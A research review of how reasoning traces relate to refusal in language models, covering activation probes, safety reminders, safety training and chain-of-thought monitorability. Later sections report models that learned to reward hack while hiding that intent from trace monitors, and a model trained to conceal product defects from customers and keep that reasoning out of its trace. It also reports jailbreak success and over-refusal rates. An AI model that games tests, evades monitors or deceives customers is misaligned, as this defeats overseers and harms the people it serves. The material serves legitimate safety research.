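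A direct test of hedging would need harmful and harmless prompts, several traces for each prompt, and separate labels for doubt about facts, the user and the rules. Stance labels cover part of this by recording which way a sentence leans, but they don't separate hedged sentences from confident ones. The question paragraphs that Kim and colleagues counted come closer to measuring doubt about whether to help. But they include both firm and tentative challenges to the request, so their link with safe answers may have little to do with hedging.

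## Is the outcome settled before the visible reasoning?

Most changes of stance in a trace come after the outcome is settled, but that does not show when it was settled. The prompt may settle whether the model refuses before it writes anything, as the performance view holds, or the first few sentences of the trace may settle it and the rest may only repeat them. If the prompt settles it, monitoring the trace adds nothing to monitoring the prompt, but if the first few sentences do, monitoring them adds a great deal.

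### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested how well a model's activations at the first token of its trace predict whether it will refuse. They had four open-weight models answer 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts once each, compressed the activations to 100 values, and trained a probe on them. On held-out prompts, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 within the harmful and harmless sets and 0.90 to 0.97 with the sets pooled. Balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%. The within-set figures are more informative because a probe could do well on the pooled set just by telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

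A classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52 for three of the models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. This is probably because models open most of their traces in the same way. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 usually began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse.

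To find where the signal comes from, Ri and colleagues trained more probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt. Prediction was weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end. Some of that rise is unavoidable because a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations partway through a request can't reflect the rest of it. Still, much of the information is clearly present before the trace begins.

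The researchers also measured how far apart refusals and compliant answers were at each point in the trace:

J = ‖μ_R − μ_C‖² / V

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations for the two groups, and V is the variance within the groups. J was high at the first token, low through the middle of the trace and high again at the end, in the four main models and five others. In the middle of a trace, activations also vary with whatever the current sentence is about, which raises V, so the dip doesn't have to mean that the decision was open again.

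The input to the first-token probe depends only on the prompt and the trace's first word, so the probe makes the same prediction for any two traces that share both, even if one ends in refusal and the other in compliance. Its success therefore comes almost entirely from distinguishing between prompts. A classifier given the prompt might do equally well, but the control that uses the first word's text doesn't test this.

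### Variation after part of the trace

Ri and colleagues then looked at how much the outcome could still vary once part of the trace was in place. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and generated eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

This measure of disagreement is 1 when half of the answers refuse, 0.19 when 5% refuse, and 0 when they all agree. The average was below 0.2 in every model after 20% of the trace, and it fell further at later cuts. If coin tosses decided whether each answer refused, the average would be 0.875, slightly less than 1 because eight tosses often split unevenly.

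An average just below 0.2 could mean that almost every cut has a refusal rate near 5% or 95%, or that four in five cuts have a rate of exactly 0% or 100% and the fifth has a rate near 50%. In the second case, the outcome at that fifth of cuts would still depend heavily on later reasoning.

The measure also compares answers from the same cut only with each other, not with the answer after the full trace. If all eight answers comply at the 20% cut and all eight refuse at the 80% cut, the variance is zero at both cuts, even though the reasoning between them reversed the outcome. Such reversals are probably uncommon, since most prompts had the same majority outcome even with the trace turned off, but low variance alone can't rule them out.

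The earliest cut, a fifth of the way through the trace, also comes too late to separate the prompt's influence from that of the opening sentences. In a 500-token trace, the first fifth is 100 tokens, enough for several sentences. To separate the two influences, researchers have to compare different traces from the same prompt.

### Holding the trace fixed

Yamaguchi and colleagues made this comparison with 2,446 prompts, 1,946 from five safety benchmarks and 500 extra borderline ones. Each of four models wrote five traces per prompt and five final answers per trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) without seeing the trace. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores across all 25 answers and the average standard deviation among the five answers that shared a trace.

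Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer after one trace scores 0 while every answer after the other scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each trace, so the choice of trace explains all of the variation. If the trace made no difference, the standard deviation within each trace would be about as large as the standard deviation across all the answers.

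| Model | Average compliance score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace cut the variation by about half in the two distilled DeepSeek models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace causally influences refusal. The design supports this conclusion because all runs on a prompt start from the same activations and can differ only through random token choices, first in the trace and then in the answer.

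The size of the effect is less certain, because five answers tend to vary less than 25, even if the trace has no influence. If every answer to a prompt independently had a 5% chance of full compliance and otherwise refused, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.18 across 25 answers and 0.09 across five. The smaller sample alone could therefore produce much of the drop in the first three models, but not the drop in GPT-OSS-20B, because it would reduce the variation in such yes-or-no outcomes by at most about 60%.

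Individual prompts provide stronger evidence. One was a request for instructions on identity theft and the use of stolen credit cards. The researchers sampled ten answers from each of the distilled Llama model's five traces. For two traces, all ten answers complied fully, and for the other three, all ten were refusals. Random variation between answers would almost never produce this split, so the outcome for this prompt was settled during the trace.

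A model that always refuses a request may still reach that refusal by reasoning, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, so consistent answers don't prove that the decision came before the trace.

### The opening sentence

To find where in the trace the outcome became fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues used prompts like the one about identity theft, where different traces led to different outcomes but answers from the same trace agreed. They picked 32 of these prompts at random for the distilled Llama model and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B, then resampled the traces after each sentence.

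In the distilled model, the variation dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole trace. The researchers suggest that distillation may partly explain this difference. A distilled model learns by copying another model's traces, so it may pick up the form of deliberation without all of its function. OpenAI instead trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment. But the two models also differ in size and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

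The researchers then had the distilled Llama model continue opening sentences it had written, 15 times each. They repeated this with the distilled Qwen model, which had learned from the same teacher. The table shows the key part of each opening for the identity-theft prompt, with average compliance scores.

| Opening of the trace | Distilled Llama | Distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
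| "someone is asking how to commit identity theft" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone could commit identity theft" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All five openings restate the same request without any refusal or mention of a rule. Yet the first led the Llama model to refuse every time, and the last led it to comply almost every time.

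The researchers list 28 openings across this prompt and five others, but do not discuss a pattern in the wording. Nine openings describe the user, or "someone", as asking for something, and all nine led to average scores of 0.07 or less in the Llama model and 0.15 or less in the Qwen model. Average scores for the other 19, most of which take on the task in the first person, ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Presenting the request as another person's may put the model in a position to judge it, whereas with "I'm trying to figure out how" the model has already started the task.

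The opening sentence could be a useful marker, with better causal support than most, because the researchers held the prompt constant and supplied the sentence themselves. But the openings also differ in other ways, and the researchers used prompts that the Llama model could answer either safely or unsafely. The link may not hold for models with other teachers. And if a model always begins with "The user is asking", a monitor has no other openings to compare.

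### Predictions that improve along the trace

Chan and colleagues found that a probe predicted the safety of the final answer better as it saw more of the trace, which suggests that the prompt alone does not settle the outcome. In s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 for safe answers rose roughly in a straight line, from about 50 out of 100 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The rise looked the same with reasoning budgets of 500 and 4,000 tokens. Guessing in proportion to the share of safe answers would score 27, so the prompt already contained some information about the outcome.

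They also varied how far ahead the probe had to predict. A probe that had seen at most five sentences scored 35 to 40 on distant outcomes, while one that had seen 30 to 40 sentences scored 50 to 60 even when the answer came 50 sentences later. Probes trained to predict the answer the model would give immediately did better at these distant predictions than probes trained specifically for them. This suggests that the answer the model would give partway through its reasoning often matches its final answer.

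Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half of the trace to make a reliable prediction, which seems to conflict with the strong first-token results. The scores aren't comparable, because F1, unlike AUROC, depends on how common safe answers are. The models also differ, and s1.1's reasoning training may have left its response to a harmful request less settled at the start.

In some tasks, the decision appears only at the end of the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can act or abstain. Probes at 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68, barely above the 0.63 achieved from text alone. At the end of the trace, the AUROC rose to 0.976. Part of this rise may be because the model had written its conclusion by then, but the low earlier AUROCs give no evidence that it decided in advance.

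### Easy and hard questions outside safety

Research on questions with a right answer suggests that how early the outcome is settled depends on whether the model needs to reason at all. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from partial traces in three ways: using a probe, cutting the trace and making the model answer immediately, and asking another language model whether the text so far had reached an answer.

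On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate from the beginning, while the language model reading the text reached similar accuracy only later. The reasoning model had apparently already computed its answer but kept producing text that read as if the answer were still open. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

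The researchers summarise this as a performativity rate, the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy change along the trace. A rate near 0 means that the text keeps pace with the model's internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. On the general-knowledge questions, probes could detect the answer earlier in the trace for larger models, probably because those models could recall more of the answers without working them out.

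*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar split between tasks in five small chat models prompted to think step by step. Probes were trained to predict the final answer from the last token before the reasoning. Their AUROC was above 0.99 for every model on judging whether a social interaction was acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

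Ri and colleagues deliberately used harmful prompts that models often answer, and the first token still predicted the outcome well. This evidence on refusals doesn't fit neatly with the idea that a plainly harmful request is like a recall question and a disguised one is like a science problem. But models don't necessarily reason about a prompt just because they often fail on it. A jailbreak may work so reliably on a given model that compliance is as predictable as the answer to an easy question.

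Even where reasoning clearly helps, the answer tends to become fixed before the trace ends. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise in the model's confidence the commitment boundary:

i* = the sentence i at which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Here pᵢ is the model's confidence in the answer it gives when the trace is cut after sentence i. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in pᵢ was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to jump instead of building evenly. The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. It came 43% to 68% of the way through the trace in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the benchmark, but only 13% to 23% in Google's Gemma 4.

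To check that the text before the boundary influences the answer more than the text after it, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore matters much less, but changing half its numbers still altered the answer in more than a quarter of runs.

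In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models step by step. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches that their detectors flagged, the internal signal was barely changing while the trace continued. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy.

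The average agreement hides large differences between benchmarks, from 4% for one model on a planning task to more than 90% for others on logic and general knowledge. High agreement isn't always a good sign, because a model that never settles on the correct answer and never writes it down would score 100%. The method also has no direct equivalent for refusals, because a trace can lean towards refusing without containing any one string for a program to search for.

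### Why a good forecast leaves room for the trace

The first-token probe can predict refusals well even if the trace decides many of them, so its results can be reconciled with the trace-fixing experiment. In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, a model always refuses 30, always answers 30, and refuses the other 40 half the time, depending entirely on the trace. A probe that used each prompt's exact refusal rate, but no information about the trace, would have an AUROC of 0.92 and a balanced accuracy of 80%. Both figures fall within the ranges that Ri and colleagues measured.

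Forty toss-ups in 100 prompts is probably too many for the stronger models. A toss-up between full refusal and full compliance has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so about 20 toss-ups in 100 prompts would produce the average standard deviation of 0.105 that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B. The equivalent is about 9 for GPT-OSS-20B and about 42 for the distilled Llama model. These conversions are rough because partial compliance also adds variation and the two studies used different prompts. They suggest that the prompt settles most outcomes in the stronger models and that the trace settles a minority, though a large one in the distilled models.

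A model's answer can be predictable before it writes any reasoning and still change as it reasons. Cox and colleagues tested both properties. Replacing a model's reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of its answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the answers rarely depended on the written reasoning. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that led to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. Written reasoning helped least on that task, which suggests that the models could reach an answer without it but often changed that answer when the reasoning contradicted it.

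When Yang, Yu and colleagues forced the trace to begin with the word "Safety", the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the distilled Qwen model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model. The prompts had not changed, so they cannot have settled the outcome on their own. The refusal cliff, a drop in the refusal signal over the last few tokens of a trace, suggests that the outcome can also reverse late without outside interference.

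Experiments that alter activations suggest that both the early internal state and the text of the reasoning affect the outcome. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before it began to reason to predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases with very high confidence. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace often rationalised the new choice. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that a similar push reversed 39% of the distilled Llama model's refusals when the original trace was kept and 70% when it was removed, which suggests that the text helps sustain a refusal.

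An early probe that seems to detect a decision may also be detecting only the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on activations taken just before a model named a wrong candidate while working through a puzzle. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. The problem isn't universal, because with Qwen3-8B and general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate.

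Ri and colleagues' probe could be detecting a decision to refuse, how harmful the prompt looks, or the opening sentence the model is about to write. Any of these would predict the answer. Researchers could separate them by sampling several traces per prompt and comparing a probe at the end of the prompt with one at the end of the first sentence. If the second probe did much better on traces from the same prompt, the opening sentence would be adding information not in the prompt. The results for the distilled Llama model suggest it would, at least for borderline requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, where the outcome of such requests becomes fixed more gradually, a monitor would probably have to read well past the first sentence.

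## What happens when safety markers are inserted or trained for

Developers can insert a safety marker while the model is reasoning, or train the model to write it. Both methods test the deliberation view, which predicts that adding the marker will make answers safer with few extra refusals of harmless requests. With either method, the marker may become a worse predictor of safe answers, because it now appears for reasons other than the model's assessment of the request.

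### Inserting a reminder into the trace

The simplest insertion method, SafePath, puts a short safety primer at the start of the trace. PSR interrupts the model periodically and has it reflect on its reasoning so far. After finding more self-questioning before safe answers, Kim and colleagues developed SafeRemind, which measures entropy to decide when to intervene.

Each time the model finishes a line of its trace, SafeRemind calculates the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. If the entropy is below a threshold and SafeRemind has not reached its limit on reminders, it adds a safety reminder to the trace, chosen at random from a prepared list. The model then continues as if it had written the reminder itself. The method needs no training and no second model.

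Kim and colleagues tested it on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The share of answers that LlamaGuard 3 classified as safe rose from 53% to 90% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 45% to 90.5% on HarmBench, another such set. Fine-tuning the model on SafeChain, a collection of safety traces, raised the shares only to 74% and 70%.

The size of the gain depends on the judge. LlamaGuard 4 rated 73% of JailbreakBench answers safe for the original model and 92% with SafeRemind, a gain of 19 points instead of 37. On the harmful prompts in XSTest, LlamaGuard 3 rated 96.5% of the answers with SafeRemind safe, but only 64.5% contained a refusal phrase. The answers rated safe without such a phrase may have been harmless partial answers or refusals that the keyword list missed.

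These results show that safety text in a trace can change this model's answers. They are weaker evidence about safety questions the model writes unprompted, because SafeRemind also adds reminders to traces where the model would not have written any.

### The cost on harmless prompts

Ri and colleagues compared all three methods on their own harmful and harmless prompts, using four models that Kim and colleagues had not tested. Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate, in percent.

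| Model | No reminder | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 |

SafeRemind cut Olmo's attack success rate by more than half but doubled its over-refusal rate. With any of the three methods, Phi-4-Reasoning refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that reminders either do little or improve safety but increase over-refusal.

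With SafeRemind, Olmo becomes readier to refuse, but it also gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its d′, which measures this ability, rises from about 0.26 to 0.58. If Olmo had only become readier to refuse, an over-refusal rate of 44.9% would have come with an attack success rate of about 45%, not 32.5%. Roughly two thirds of the drop in attack success rate therefore comes from greater readiness to refuse, and one third from better discrimination. In Phi-4-Reasoning, d′ falls from 0.36 to about −0.1, and in GPT-OSS-20B it barely changes. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that a model's responses to harmful and harmless prompts vary equally.

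The choice of models may partly explain why the results differ from Kim and colleagues'. The distilled DeepSeek models are the ones whose answers depended heavily on how the trace began, so a reminder had more opportunity to change their answers. Ri and colleagues also chose harmful prompts that models often answer.

Carefully timing the insertion seems to add little. SafePath's primer at the start of the trace produced a lower attack success rate than SafeRemind in three of the four models, usually with slightly more over-refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate was nearly 13 points lower. This fits the evidence that the opening of a trace has an outsized influence.

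Ri and colleagues also counted swings in stance after the reminders. In Olmo, all three methods reduced both the total number of swings and the number that significantly affected the answer by more than 60%. The researchers take this as a sign that reminders suppress the little deliberation there was.

But an effective early reminder would reduce swings even if it made the model reconsider the request, because a trace that leans towards refusal throughout has no swings.

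### Training on safety-rich traces

Training can change a model more than a reminder can, and it removes the need to intervene in every trace. Ri and colleagues tested several methods that teach models to write more about safety:

- STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples whose traces reason from written policies.
- R1-ACT uses traces that include an explicit step for assessing harm.
- SafeKey adds training objectives that encourage a key sentence in which the model realises that a request is dangerous.
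- ThinkSafe steers a model towards refusal, collects the safety traces it writes, and trains the model on them.

They also tested RAPO, which Wei and colleagues based on their finding that complex jailbreaks need more safety reasoning. In a warm-up stage, the model learns to begin its trace with a separate paragraph about safety, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless. If it learned to do this only for harmful prompts, it might skip the analysis when a request looks innocent, as good jailbreaks do.

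Reinforcement learning then gives each response the sum of two rewards. The first comes from a judge model, which rates the prompt's complexity on a three-level scale and checks whether the safety paragraph is detailed enough for that level. The judge also marks down excessive analysis, so that the model cannot raise its reward by padding. The second reward is +1 if the model refuses a harmful request or properly helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. On WildJailbreak, RAPO reduced the success rate of attacks on a distilled DeepSeek model from 68.7% to 5.6%.

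The results of Ri and colleagues are much less uniform. The cells again give attack success and over-refusal rates, in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
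| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |

RAPO raised both attack success and over-refusal in Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced attack success by 52 points but raised over-refusal by 29. In Olmo, attack success fell from 70.6% to 17.7%, while over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.9%.

Qwen3-8B and Olmo both became readier to refuse, which Ri and colleagues describe as a trade of helpfulness for safety. But both models also became better at telling harmful from harmless requests, with d′ rising from 0.43 to 0.78 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.26 to 0.93 in Olmo. STAR-1 gave Olmo almost the same over-refusal rate as RAPO (49.8%) but left its attack success rate at 39.2%, so extra refusals can't explain RAPO's advantage in that model.

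The most surprising result is that training GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1, whose traces reason about policies, raised its attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7%. Over-refusal fell from 44.9% to 14.8%, so the model answered more of both harmful and harmless requests. Its d′, which measures how well its refusals separate the two, fell from 0.76 to 0.47. SafeKey had nearly the same effect.

Fine-tuning on another model's traces may have disrupted GPT-OSS-20B's deliberative alignment training without replacing it with anything as reliable. ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own traces, reduced attack success to 18.8%, which fits this explanation. But STAIR, which also trains on a model's own traces, left GPT-OSS-20B's attack success rate unchanged and raised over-refusal to 68.6%, so the source of the traces cannot fully explain the results.

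Models trained on their own traces still had a strong refusal signal at the first token, but their traces contained fewer swings of every kind. Training on outside traces weakened the first-token signal, reducing the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average. It also made swings rarer overall, but the number that affected the answer stayed about the same. Because a larger share of the remaining swings affected the answer, they would be somewhat better evidence for a text monitor, though the models did not consistently become safer.

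### How training changes a marker's value as evidence

Training for a marker can make it common before both safe and unsafe answers. Suppose a model names a rule in 60% of the traces that end in refusal and 20% of those that end in compliance. If refusal and compliance are equally likely, a trace that names a rule has a 75% chance of ending in refusal. If the developer then rewards the model for naming rules and the rates rise to 95% and 90%, that chance falls to 51%.

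The marker in this example no longer helps the monitor much, whether the model has become safer, more dangerous or neither. The same is likely in practice with RAPO, which trains the model to open its traces with safety reasoning even when the prompt is harmless. The presence of that reasoning should be a weak predictor of a safe answer, although its verdict on the request may still be a strong one. RAPO's second reward encourages correct answers, but a response can earn the reward for good safety reasoning even if the answer doesn't follow that reasoning.

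SafeRemind inserts reminders regardless of what the model intends, so a monitor has to ignore them and judge what the model writes next. Otherwise, a program that counts self-questions would count the inserted reminders as the model's own.

### Penalties on the written reasoning

Developers can also train against warning signs, which may teach a model to stop writing them. The best-known evidence concerns reward hacking, where a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the task. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that reasoning models often stated such plans openly in their traces, and that another language model could flag them.

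The researchers then made that monitor part of the training reward. Limited optimisation produced a more capable and better-behaved model, but with too much, the model learned to hide its intent in the trace while continuing to hack at a significant rate.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a newer case from Google, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose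 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that counted hacking terms would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, silent hacks became about four times as common, while hacks mentioned in the trace fell by only about a tenth. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, so the penalty on the text is the most likely cause.

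Accidentally grading reasoning traces during training does not always have a measurable effect. OpenAI found that graders could read the traces during parts of training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It saw no clear reduction in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis, and mentions that Anthropic has also graded traces by accident. The amount of pressure on the traces probably matters, as it did in OpenAI's original experiment.

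Training may make traces harder to monitor even if graders never see them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their traces say. This ability is an imperfect proxy for monitorability, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so.

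These cases are about reward hacking, so applying them to refusals takes some extrapolation. A developer might penalise the excuses that models invent for complying with harmful requests, such as "perhaps they are a researcher". The model could respond by refusing more often, or by complying without writing the excuse. The developer would have to check the final answers to know which had happened, and if the model was still complying, the monitor would have lost a warning sign.

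### Rewarding traces for being informative

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can train traces without corrupting them if they reward a trace for making the model's own final answer more predictable than the prompt alone does. The method does not look for safety text or penalise bad intentions.

For each prompt x, the model writes n traces, each followed by an answer. The reward for trace zᵢ with answer oᵢ is

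reward = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the answer, and |oᵢ| is the answer's length in tokens. The first logarithm measures how likely the answer is after its own trace, and the second measures how likely it is when averaged over all n traces for that prompt.

Suppose a refusal of the request about the neighbour's lock is a single token, and the model would refuse with probability 0.9 after one trace and 0.1 after another. The average probability is 0.5, so a refusal after the first trace earns a reward of log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both traces, the reward is log(0.9/0.9), which is zero, because the particular trace adds no information beyond the prompt.

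Averaged over many samples, this reward estimates the conditional mutual information between trace and answer, which is how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer once the prompt is known. The method needs no labels for harmful behaviour. It also doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't directly train the model to fool one.

The training method includes two safeguards. The first caps the reward for the most informative traces in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. The second penalises the model for changing which answers it gives after a given trace. Without that penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases a private meaning, and its traces would be informative only to itself.

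The method was tested on the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, with traces of up to 500 tokens. Traces were resampled from various points, and their answers were labelled safe or unsafe. A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then predicted the label from the question and the partial trace, while a probe predicted it from the activations. The table shows the percentages before and after training.

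| Benchmark | Unsafe answers | Balanced accuracy, text monitor | Balanced accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7 → 19.0 | 63.8 → 74.6 | 71.4 → 80.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1 → 22.4 | 68.1 → 73.4 | 74.1 → 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9 → 22.8 | 64.5 → 69.8 | 68.5 → 73.6 |

Both kinds of prediction improved on all three benchmarks, even though the traces became slightly shorter. When the researchers rewarded length instead, the text monitor's balanced accuracy fell by three to five points. On SORRY-Bench, prediction improved while the share of unsafe answers barely changed, so the method does more than make the model refuse. All three benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so these results don't show how the training affects harmless ones.

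The gains are less consistent for a monitor meant to catch unsafe answers. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the text monitor's F1 rose from 48.2 to 52.4 on HarmBench and from 44.3 to 50.4 on SORRY-Bench, but fell from 57.7 to 53.9 on StrongREJECT. Unsafe answers had become rarer on that benchmark, which tends to lower precision.

With the penalty on changed answers removed, the share of unsafe answers on HarmBench fell to 3.7%. The monitor's F1 rose to 93.5 for safe answers but dropped to 31.2 for unsafe ones. The F1 for safe answers was high mainly because nearly every answer was safe, so it is misleading on its own.

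On these benchmarks, training did not increase the traces' causal influence on the answers, but it did make the two match more closely. Fewer partial traces contained a plan to comply with a harmful request when the answer that followed was safe. The training therefore made the traces better evidence of whether an answer would be safe, without making the model deliberate more. This result is consistent with the partial-evidence view but would not be expected under the deliberation view.

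Anwar and colleagues also used the method to repair traces that earlier training had damaged. A small Qwen model had learned to cheat on programming tests and evade a monitor reading its traces. It cheated in 86.3% of cases, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the repair, the model cheated in 26.6% of cases, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

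A second model, built on GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers and to keep its reasoning about this out of the trace. Further training reduced outright denials of a defect from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The method could also help when developers shorten traces to save money, which tends to remove information a monitor needs. After one such round of shortening, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on graduate-level science questions while keeping 80% of the token savings.

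A model can make its answer predictable by copying it into the trace. The researchers removed the copies they could detect, and the monitors did almost as well without them. A harder problem is that the reward covers the whole wording of the answer, most of which has nothing to do with safety. A model could earn the reward by settling the format or tone in the trace without stating whether it will help.

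The objective also cannot guarantee that a model will not learn to hide its reasoning selectively. Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish whether the gains persist under continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion, especially as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

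## How well people, text classifiers and activation probes predict the answer

A trace can contain good evidence about the answer that some readers fail to use. In 2025, Chan and colleagues compared how well people, text classifiers, language models and an activation probe could predict from a harmful prompt and a reasoning trace whether the final answer would be safe. The probe did best. People given labelled examples to study did slightly worse than people given none.

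### A contest between readers

The harmful prompts came from StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. Five open-weight models answered them: three sizes of s1.1 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each benchmark's judge labelled the answers. Most comparisons used traces of up to 500 tokens. Cutting the traces after every sentence gave 10,263 partial traces from s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT alone.

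The researchers tried several kinds of text monitor. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on labelled traces. They prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and the reasoning model o4-mini with a description of the task and, in some tests, 100 labelled examples. They also applied the benchmarks' judges to the trace instead of the answer, and counted a trace judged harmful as a prediction of an unsafe answer. The table shows F1 scores for s1.1-7B, with "safe" as the positive class.

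| Method | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses in proportion to the share of safe answers | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| Always "safe" (calculated from that share) | 43 | 39 | 50 |
| ModernBERT | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Benchmark's judge, reading the trace | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Probe | 69 | 71 | 74 |

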